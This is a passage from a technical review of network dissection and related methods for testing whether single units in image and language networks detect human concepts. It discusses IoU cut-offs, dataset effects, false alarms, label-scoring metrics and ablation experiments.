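|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The mixtures did up to four times as well for some colours. When they did worse, it was often because there were too few examples. In layer 5, the mixture did worse on the second test for 133 concepts, and 103 of these had no more than 20 positive training images. Concepts covering less than 1% of the image also caused trouble in the outlining test.

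Mixtures have a built-in advantage because each single unit is a special case of a mixture. Testing on held-out images guards against mixtures that only memorize the training examples, but extra flexibility can still help a mixture capture information that no single unit carries. The outlining test computes overlap only on images that contain the concept, so neither a unit nor a mixture scores lower for responding to other images. The second test does include images without the concept, but there Fong and Vedaldi picked the single unit by its weight in the mixture instead of trying every unit, which may have put single units at a slight disadvantage.

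The useful mixtures were often fairly small. Performance at outlining concepts with layer 5 peaked at about 8 of the 256 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognizing a scene took about 15 units, and most other categories levelled off by 50. For 82% of the concepts, units with higher IoU scores also tended to have larger positive weights in the mixture. A single-unit label is therefore a reasonable but usually incomplete clue to where a network represents a concept. In many images containing a dog or a train, the best single unit for that concept marked none of the right pixels.

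Fong and Vedaldi also found single units that matched several concepts. Unit 66 in layer 5 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Whether that counts as three concepts or one depends on whether the dictionary has an entry for farm animal torsos. In the first layer, about 15% of the units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts in the outlining test. Some sharing is unavoidable there, because 682 concepts divided among 64 units averages almost 11 per unit.

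Single units can also be compared with a rotation chosen to fit the data. Principal component analysis finds the mixture of units that varies most across a set of images, then the mixture at right angles to the first that varies most, and so on. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the most important of these components explained an AlexNet trained on ImageNet more completely than the most important units did, and were easier to interpret. So AlexNet's units are better than a random rotation of them, but a rotation fitted to the data can apparently improve on them.

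### Which networks had more detectors?

Bau and colleagues also used the counts to compare networks, taking the last convolutional layer of each. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet-161 second. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that object detectors are more useful for scenes because recognizing a scene involves recognizing several objects in it.

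Self-supervised networks learn without human labels, from tasks such as putting the pieces of an image back in order or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of them, trained to colour black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors, as expected of a network that had never received colour as input. This agreement with expectation is some of the best evidence that the counts reflect what networks learn.

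The low counts for self-supervised networks don't necessarily mean they learned fewer concepts. In Fong and Vedaldi's comparison, learned mixtures of units improved on single units by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, but five to six in self-supervised ones. The self-supervised networks evidently spread concepts over more units, much of which a count of single-unit matches misses.

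Bau and colleagues also varied how they trained an AlexNet on Places205.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Three different random starts | About 50.0% | Similar counts |
| No dropout (randomly disabling units in training) | 49.2% | More textures, fewer objects |
| Batch normalization (rescaling each layer's values in training) | 50.5% | Far fewer |

Networks trained from different starting weights had similar counts, which suggests that the other differences aren't due to chance, although there was only one network of each kind. The network with batch normalization was the most accurate but had far fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, with an effect like that of their random rotation. If so, something else in larger networks must outweigh this effect, because ResNet-152 uses batch normalization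 throughout and still had the most detectors.

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs. Bau and colleagues looked for a general shift from matching textures to matching objects, but didn't find one. Some individual units did change, and Zhou and colleagues describe two that first matched roads and later matched cars and aeroplanes. When they continued training an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of its 256 units kept their concepts. Most of the other 117 moved to something with a similar shape, texture or colour, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls.

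Networks with more object detectors also tended to have features that gave higher accuracy on other image collections. But the networks fell into two clusters, and those trained on labels scored higher on both measures than the self-supervised ones. Two such clusters can produce a correlation even if the number of detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each cluster, so the correlation is weak evidence that one leads to the other.

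### Do more units simply get more matches?

Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the layer matched many more concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more would not help it classify scenes. Another possibility is that the layer had already matched most of the easy concepts in Broden.

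The widened network also lacked the original's fully connected layers, and the average of each unit's activation map fed directly into the final prediction. This change could itself encourage units to match concepts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width.

In the 2017 article, Zhou and colleagues say that the method's count of unique detectors might be biased towards large networks. Suppose that each unit in any network has a 30% chance of passing the cut-off, and that each unit that passes is equally likely to match any of 200 concepts. The units are then equally good in every network, but a large network is expected to have many more unique detectors than a small one.

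| Units in the layer | Expected number of different concepts | Concepts per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 0.25 |
| 768 | 137 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 191 | 0.09 |

Layer width affects how the architectures rank, because AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, VGG-16's has 512 and ResNet-152's has 2,048. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 came first. They reasonably preferred the undivided count because it reflects how many concepts a network covers, but that count does not show that ResNet's individual units are more meaningful. The ratio doesn't show whether they are either, because it penalizes wide layers when several units match the same concept.

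A fairer comparison would count the concepts matched by random samples of, say, 256 units from each network. Ecologists use a similar method to compare the number of species in areas where they collected different numbers of animals. Unequal numbers of units don't affect the rotation result, because the layer has 256 units before and after. They also don't affect the comparisons of training data, dropout and batch normalization, because the architecture otherwise stayed the same.

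### The return to single units in 2026

After 2017, many researchers lost confidence in single units because some responded to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has units uses the same unit for unrelated concepts. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Like Fong and Vedaldi's mixtures, these features combine units, but they are learned without labelled concepts.

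Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this change of direction rested on a misreading. One of the best-known mixed units, in InceptionV1 (which Bau and colleagues call GoogLeNet), responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Bau and colleagues had seen similar cases, such as a GoogLeNet unit that matched both jets and white ellipsoids, and described them as generalizations.

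Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Smaller versions had units for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had separate units for different kinds of car. If networks were combining unrelated concepts in single units to save space, the smaller versions should have had more incoherent units instead.

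Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, considered separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". Network dissection fixed both choices in advance, with the 0.5% threshold and Broden's list of concepts. Without such limits, Cammarata can recognize a V shape that no dictionary contains, but can also more easily find a common theme after the fact, as Szegedy and colleagues did with their strokes. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the same news report.

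In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to help write descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model then used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a stricter check than asking whether a description suits the top examples, although random text is easy to rule out. They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%, so its predictions at any moment depend mostly on a small share of the neurons.

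*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's estimate of 90%.

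Network dissection looked only at what activates a unit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also measured what a neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in a passage about password cracking and in one about the Gospels. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely, as in the program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, although its inputs alone make it look like a mixture of unrelated topics. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

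These results make it more plausible that single units are meaningful, but they mostly concern language models, and a coherent unit is not necessarily better than a learned mixture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the mixtures learned by sparse autoencoders do.

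Fong and Vedaldi's result can hold even if nearly every unit has a single function. They started from a concept and asked how well one unit could detect it, whereas Cammarata starts from a unit and asks what it does. If ten units each responded to a different breed of dog, all ten would be easy to interpret, but detecting dogs in general would take a combination of them. Shone and Dunlap describe something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

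## Is a unit that matches a concept a detector of it?

Network dissection counts a unit as a detector of a concept when the overlap between them, measured by IoU, exceeds 0.04. In everyday use, a detector of lamps would usually be active where there is a lamp, and there would usually be a lamp where it is active. The share of lamp pixels on which the unit is active is its recall, and the share of its active pixels that belong to lamps is its precision. IoU combines the two:

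1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

At the cut-off IoU of 0.04, 1 / IoU is 25, so the reciprocals of precision and recall add up to 26. A unit can therefore reach the cut-off with precision and recall of only 7.7% each.

### What does a score of 0.04 require?

The precision and recall a unit needs depend on the concept's size relative to the area the unit marks. If the concept covers r times as many pixels as the unit marks, precision is r times recall, and the unit needs a precision of (1 + r) / 26 to reach the cut-off. In the earlier lamp example, where r is 4, a unit counts as a lamp detector with a precision of 19% and a recall of 5%, which means it can miss 95% of the lamp area.

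Even so, chance alone would rarely produce that much overlap, which for lamps is nearly ten times the chance level. If a concept covers a share s of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the overlap at the cut-off is (1/s + 200) / 26 times the chance level. This ratio is at least 8 for any concept whose size allows a match. A match is therefore decent evidence that a unit's activity is associated with a concept, but much weaker evidence that the unit is a detector of it. The evidence is weakest for rare concepts, because the program picks the best of 1,197 candidates and one strong response can cover most of a small object.

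La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured precision and recall for the labels that network dissection gave to the last layer of ResNet-18, a network trained on scenes. The averages were:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 |
| Share of the unit's active pixels inside the labelled concept | 14% |
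| Share of the concept's pixels on which the unit is active | 15% |
| Share of images with the concept in which the active area touches it | 58% |
| Share of images with strong activity in which that activity touches the concept | 14% |

A typical unit's strong activity overlapped its concept in more than half of the images containing that concept, but most of the activity was elsewhere. These averages probably include labels with an IoU below 0.04, since the standard deviation of the IoU was 0.03. Most of the labels were also for scenes, which fill the whole image, so a unit that marks a small region can cover only a little of a scene.

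A label can also pass the IoU threshold because it names one part of what a unit responds to. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco give an example in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021). It comes from compositional explanations, a later method that describes a unit by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The unit's best single concept had an IoU of 0.049, enough for the unit to count as a detector. Adding more concepts, including several kinds of sports ground, raised the IoU to 0.169. "Sports grounds" would describe this unit better than any single concept in the dictionary.

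However, longer descriptions have an advantage, because the search keeps adding whatever raises the IoU most. In the same study, descriptions with three concepts had a higher IoU than single labels for 99.8% of the units in ResNet-18. Makinwa and colleagues therefore compared the longer descriptions and single labels by detection accuracy, the share of images containing the described concept in which the unit's active area touches it. By this measure, single labels did better for 56% of the units. But a unit that was active everywhere would have perfect detection accuracy, so false alarms need to be measured too.

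### Why does the label change with the threshold?

The IoU of two regions can be no higher than the size of the smaller one divided by the size of the larger one. A unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels therefore cannot reach the 0.04 threshold for a concept that covers more than an eighth of them. It also cannot reach the threshold for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of them, even if it marks the whole concept.

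These limits are approximate because only images labelled for the concept's category count. For example, a unit may mark more or less than 0.5% of the images labelled for textures.

The ceiling also helps explain why the labels of the horse and painting units that Zhou and colleagues described both changed to "brown" at loose thresholds. The table shows the highest IoU any unit could reach for each concept if horses cover 0.3% of the pixels and brown covers 10%.

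| Share of pixels the unit marks | Highest IoU for "horse" | Highest IoU for "brown" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4% | 0.075 | 0.40 |

"Brown" can barely pass at a threshold of 0.5%, and "horse" can barely pass at 4%. At 4%, even a unit that marks every horse perfectly could get the label "brown" if enough of its remaining active area is brown. The threshold affects the label because it changes how large a concept the unit can match, as well as how many of the unit's weaker responses are included.

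Those weaker responses can differ from the strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and found the best description of each range, using up to three concepts. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that only about 15% responded to related concepts in all five ranges, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. A label based on the top 0.5% of activations may therefore leave out much of what a unit responds to.

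The lowest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, but its descriptions were mostly combinations of colours such as "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks received the same kinds of description, so La Rosa and colleagues treat these descriptions as defaults that appear when activity is unrelated to any particular concept. Large regions overlap substantially by chance. If a unit and a concept each cover half of the pixels independently, their expected IoU is 0.33. If the unit covers 0.5% and the concept 2%, it is 0.004. An IoU of 0.04 can therefore be better evidence of a real association than an IoU of 0.27.

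### Is the cut-off too low?

The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak. He objects that the IoU cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that the inventors of network dissection did not justify it. He also points out that even their best published examples had an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, he adds, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units matched "airplane".

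The complaint about the missing justification is fair, because the stable ranking of networks under different cut-offs does not show that any particular unit above 0.04 is a detector.

The low maximum is less damaging than it looks. Freiesleben reads an IoU of 0.3 as a 30% match, but a concept that covers 2% of the pixels can reach at most 0.25. Outlining objects is also difficult for networks built to do it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues used such a network to mark objects automatically, and its average IoU on objects was 23.4%. A single unit with a coarse activation map, trained only to help classify scenes, could hardly be expected to do better.

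The unmatched concepts are harder to interpret. Some may be too rare or too common to pass, some may be irrelevant to the network's task, and others may be spread over several units. The 37 airplane units could respond to different views or parts of an airplane, so they don't contradict the claim that single units match concepts. But the phrase "the airplane detector" is misleading, because it implies that the network represents the concept in only one unit.

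Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. IoU is relevant only to the first condition.

### Different photographs, different labels

Broden's limited vocabulary is one reason a unit may get a poor label or none, and Zhou and colleagues expected later versions to include more concepts. The choice of photographs also matters, even when two collections have labels for many of the same objects.

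In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected one ResNet-18 twice, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, both parts of Broden. ADE20K consists mostly of whole scenes, while people, animals and vehicles are more prominent in Pascal. Of the 123 units that passed the cut-off with both datasets, about half received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 in the full list in the appendix).

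| Unit | ADE20K label | Pascal label | IoU with ADE20K | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Boat | Boat | 0.043 | 0.213 |
| 445 | Car | Car | 0.201 | 0.093 |
| 446 | Pool table | TV monitor | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

The researchers did not count differences that are only a matter of vocabulary, such as "plant" and "potted plant". Not all the large differences involve a label that barely passed, since the "pool table" match for unit 446 was among the strongest in the list. The score could also change a great deal when the label stayed the same. The boat unit scored five times as high with Pascal as with ADE20K, where a cut-off of 0.045 would have excluded it.

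One explanation is that these units respond to several concepts, and each collection reveals a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both of their labels. But a unit can score low on a concept it does respond to, because the activation threshold also depends on the photographs. Suppose a unit responds strongly to dogs and less strongly to beds. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. With Pascal, dogs could account for most of the unit's top 0.5% of activations. ADE20K may have too few dogs for that, so the threshold would fall far enough to include beds.

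The score for "dog" would then be low however strongly the unit responded to dogs. If dogs filled 4% of each ADE20K image in which they appeared, they would cover 0.02% of all the pixels, the smallest share that can reach the cut-off. To find out whether a unit responds to both concepts, an experimenter could test the unit on equal numbers of images of each, using the same activation threshold for both collections.

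Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs similar to those the network was trained on. They retrained the last layer of the ResNet-18 to reproduce the network's original predictions, using one collection at a time. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20K is closer to the network's training data, though still quite different. "Pool table" is therefore probably a better guide than "horse" to what unit 239 does when the network classifies scenes, though "horse" may be the better guide for someone who plans to use the network on photographs of animals.

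Later methods rely less on images labelled with concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) points out that users of network dissection can test only Broden's concepts unless they outline new ones in their own images. Its method accepts any list of words and any unlabelled photographs, because a second network scores how well the words fit the images. Users can easily check whether a label holds for different photographs, but the second network's mistakes can affect the labels.

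### Bus units without buses

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether units that network dissection had matched with a kind of object could tell it from others. They took the units matched with "bus" in one layer of each of three networks and ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the networks, 100 from each category. Three categories were kinds of bus, so 300 photographs showed buses.

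| Network and unit | IoU for "bus" | Average activation, buses | Average activation, other images | Buses among the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet trained on scenes, 824 | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| VGG-16 trained on scenes, 191 | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| VGG-16 trained on scenes, 20 | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 494 | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
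| GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 582 | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 58 |

All 49 bus units were more active for buses on average, but none had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, and many had hardly any. IoU was a poor guide to which unit responded most selectively to buses. Unit 494 had the highest IoU in its network but no buses in its top 100, while unit 582, with a lower IoU, had the most buses of any unit. For 20 of the 49 units, the four example pictures on the website that published the dissection results did not include a bus.

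Only 0.3% of the photographs showed buses, so a unit unrelated to buses would average less than one bus in its top 100. The better units therefore had a strong bias towards buses. Gale and colleagues accept that the units are somewhat sensitive to buses but argue that they respond to too many other things to count as detectors.

Differences between their test and network dissection could make the units look worse. ImageNet gives each photograph one label for the whole image, whereas network dissection uses outlines. A photograph labelled "traffic light" might also show a bus, and the test would count a unit's correct response to the bus as a false alarm. Two of the networks had also learned from scenes, where buses are usually smaller and farther away than in ImageNet's photographs. These differences could explain some of the false alarms, but probably not why unit 494, from a network trained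 on ImageNet, had no buses in its top 100 images. Looking at those images would answer the question more directly than any of the scores.

### A butterfly unit with 99% false alarms

Gale and colleagues also studied AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly. Unit 1199 in its first fully connected layer looked like a detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of 98%. A precision of 75% would have been enough in the 2014 study in which online workers named units.

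Only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs were among those 60, which gives a recall of 5%. A threshold that admits only 60 photographs limits recall to 60 / 1,241, or 4.8%, so a perfect Monarch detector would have done practically no better. Gale and colleagues present the low recall as a sign that the precision was misleading, but it doesn't show that the unit is bad at recognizing Monarchs, because the top 60 photographs can reveal little about a unit.

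Other results do show that the unit's response was imperfect. Monarch photographs occurred at every level of its activation, and 72 of them, or 5.8%, did not activate it at all. Another test measured the share of Monarch photographs that activated a unit more than every photograph of anything else did. The highest share for any unit in the hidden layers was only 8%. This test is strict, because one unusual or wrongly labelled photograph among hundreds of thousands can sharply lower the score.

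A fairer threshold balances misses against false alarms. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall plus the share of images outside the class that fall below the threshold, minus 1. A unit that does no better than chance scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The Monarch unit scored 0.82, but more than 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs. They call this share the false alarm rate, but that term usually means the share of non-Monarch images that land above the threshold, which was far lower.

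Both figures can be true of the same unit because Monarchs are so rare. Suppose a threshold admits 90% of the Monarchs and 8% of the other images, for an informedness of 0.82. It admits 1,117 Monarchs and about 57,600 other images, so 98% of the admitted images are not Monarchs. If half of the collection had been Monarchs, that share would have been only 8%. For Monarchs to be the majority of admitted images in the actual collection, the threshold would have to admit less than 0.16% of the other images while still admitting 90% of the Monarchs.

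Any network that sorts images into 1,000 categories has to deal with rarity, so it is not just an artefact of the test. A unit with 57,600 false alarms can't identify a Monarch by itself, but the next layer combines many units. In the example, a Monarch is about 11 times as likely as another image to pass the threshold. If three such units made independent errors, about 71% of the images that passed all three thresholds would be Monarchs. Real units' errors are not fully independent, so the network would need more than three, but it can still make good use of units that are poor detectors individually.

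Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. They suggest the term might reasonably mean a unit with some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. None of the units they describe in detail comes close to this when the object is rare.

### Does an airplane unit do better?

A 2020 study by Bau and colleagues contains an apparent counterexample, although it does not mention the work of Gale and colleagues. Bau and colleagues dissected a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes, using a looser activation threshold of 1% and the outlining network in place of human labels. Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. The VGG-16 had never received a label for airplanes, only for places such as runways and hangars, which don't always contain an airplane.

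They then used the unit to classify ImageNet photographs, none of which were in the network's training data. They counted a photograph as an airplane when the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This distinguished airliners and warplanes from the other categories with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes correctly accepted and the share of other images correctly rejected, so guessing gives 50% however rare airplanes are.

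This is the same measurement as informedness on a different scale:

balanced accuracy = (1 + informedness) / 2

The Monarch unit's informedness of 0.82 is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 91%. The unit that Gale and colleagues used to argue against object detectors therefore did better on this measure than the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues used to argue for them. The comparison isn't quite fair to the airplane unit, which came from a network trained for another task and was tested on unfamiliar photographs, but the two groups' results still agree more than their conclusions do.

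The airplane unit would also have many false alarms in a natural mix of ImageNet categories. Airplanes make up two of the 1,000 categories, so if the unit accepted 85.6% of airplanes and rejected 85.6% of everything else, only about 1.2% of the images it accepted would be airplanes. The 85.6% is good evidence that the unit's response to airplanes carries over to new photographs, but not that an image that strongly activates the unit probably shows an airplane.

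### Which scores notice a wrong label?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 ways to score how well a label describes a unit. In their opening example, six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active for the first three.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
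|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" is the correct label. The first share is the same for "pet" and "animal", which is too broad, and the second is the same for "pet" and "dog", which is too narrow. IoU is higher for "pet" than for either of the others.

The names of these shares are easy to confuse. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first one recall because they ask how well the label predicts the unit's activity. Gale and colleagues ask how well the unit's activity predicts the object, so they call it precision, as this section has so far. The "precision" that the 2014 study used to pick out meaningful units is therefore "recall" in the 2025 comparison.

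Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, as if the label were too narrow, and the other adds random labels until the concept is twice as common, as if the label were too broad. A score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the units. They ran the tests on units from image and language networks and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

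Only five of the 18 scores passed, including IoU. IoU fell for 94% of the real units when labels were missing and for almost all of them when there were extra labels. The share of activating images that fit the label never fell by enough when there were extra labels. In another experiment, on units with known correct labels, IoU separated correct labels from incorrect ones better than this share did, though correlation did best. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that scores like IoU lose information by treating every activation above the threshold alike.

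They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score, and passing does not show whether 0.04 is a good cut-off. For example, removing half of the lamp labels at random lowers the lamp unit's IoU from 0.087 to 0.071, and doubling the labels with random pixels lowers it to 0.048. IoU should fall in both cases, but it stays above 0.04, so the unit remains a "lamp detector" under either faulty set of labels.

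Balanced accuracy, as used for the airplane unit, failed the test with missing labels, again because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to everything that flies, and flying things other than airplanes, such as birds and kites, appear in 3% of the images. The unit would respond to every airplane and to only about 3% of the images without one, so its balanced accuracy as an airplane detector would be 98.5%. A high value therefore can't show that "airplane" is the right label, because the unit may respond to a broader category.

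Network dissection's check with human raters used only each unit's top patches. This was close to the kind of check that failed the test with extra labels, and Oikarinen and colleagues list it as one of that kind. Raters could reject "crosswalk" for a unit that responded to other stripes, but "furniture" would fit the top patches of a chair unit perfectly. The program partly guards against this because it picks labels by IoU, which is lower for labels that are too broad. But the raters' approval doesn't show how many chairs or lamps the units missed.

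A better check would include images that activate the unit weakly or not at all. Most of these would be uninformative for a "lamp" unit, because most photographs neither show a lamp nor activate the unit strongly. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) therefore shows raters the most informative images more often and corrects for the uneven selection, which reduces the cost about thirtyfold compared with picking images evenly. A statistical method for combining unreliable ratings then reduces the number of ratings needed about fivefold more. Raters can then judge how well a label fits the unit's activity across all the images, including those of lamps to which the "lamp" unit does not respond.

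## Does the network use the units that were matched?

A unit can overlap closely with lamps and still have no influence on the network's decisions. IoU depends only on the layers up to the unit, while the unit's effect on the output depends on the layers after it. Suppose a scene classifier computes its score for "bedroom" from three units:

score = 3 × bed + 1 × window + 0 × lamp

The lamp unit could outline every lamp perfectly, but its weight is zero, so it never affects the score.

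*LINE* (2026) describes an experiment that used a generative model to erase the object named in a unit's label and keep the rest of the photograph. Erasing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activity of the matching ResNet-50 units almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than overlap that the objects activate the units, but it doesn't show what the classifier does with the units.

### Switching a unit off

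The usual test is ablation, which means switching a unit off and measuring the network's accuracy again. The experimenter sets the unit's output to a fixed value, usually zero, for every image and leaves everything else unchanged.

Ablating a unit by setting it to a fixed value has the same kind of confound as covering a patch with grey, because both add information as well as removing it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the information the unit carried, from spoofing, the effect of the false information that the replacement adds. Spoofing can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

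Suppose two lamp units always have equal values, and the score is

score = 3 × bed + 2 × (lamp₁ − lamp₂)

Lamps never affect this score, because the two units cancel. In a photograph where both have the value 4, setting lamp₂ to zero raises the score by 8. An experimenter would conclude that the unit matters, although the network did not use lamps until the ablation stopped the units from cancelling.

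Li and Janson reduce spoofing by searching for the constant value that does the least damage. If another constant does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing, since neither constant carries any information about the input. They tested this on a task in which the language model GPT-2-small has to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the component's average value. Even the best constant can't remove spoofing completely. In the lamp example, no fixed value for lamp₂ would match lamp₁ in every photograph.

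These percentages may not apply to image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that replacing a unit's output with zero did less damage in convolutional networks than replacing it with the average value. One possible reason is that rectification often makes a unit's output exactly zero, so later layers have received that value many times. The ablation experiments on image networks described below mostly use zero.

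Ablation can also miss a unit's importance. If two units carry the same information, removing only one may not change the network's output, just as covering one of two wheels may leave the label "car" unchanged.

### Selective units that seemed not to matter

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured this with a selectivity index:

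selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" ablated units one at a time in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. It compared each unit's selectivity with the increase in the network's error on test images when that unit was ablated. On MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship. On ImageNet,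 removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

Batch normalization also made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand networks "may be misleading".

This doesn't directly contradict network dissection, because a unit can match a concept without being selective for a class. Suppose a unit detects trees perfectly, and trees are equally common in 183 of 365 kinds of scene and absent from the rest. If the unit's average activity is 1 in the kinds of scene with trees and 0 in the others, μ_rest is 182/364 = 0.5 and its selectivity is only 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features like this.

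The index can also be high for a unit that usually fails to respond to its class. If a unit has an activation of 10 for a tenth of the images in one class and 0 for the rest, its average for that class is 1. If its average for the other classes is 0.1, its selectivity is (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.82. Gale and colleagues found that the index gave misleadingly high estimates in AlexNet. Some of the "selective" units that seemed not to matter may therefore have been poor detectors.

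### A small average can hide a large loss

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class separately. The following invented example, with 365 equally common classes, shows why the per-class measurements matter.

| Unit removed | Loss in one class | Loss in each of the other 364 | Overall loss |
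|---|---|---|---|
| Selective unit | 30 points | 0 | 0.08 points |
| Unselective unit | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

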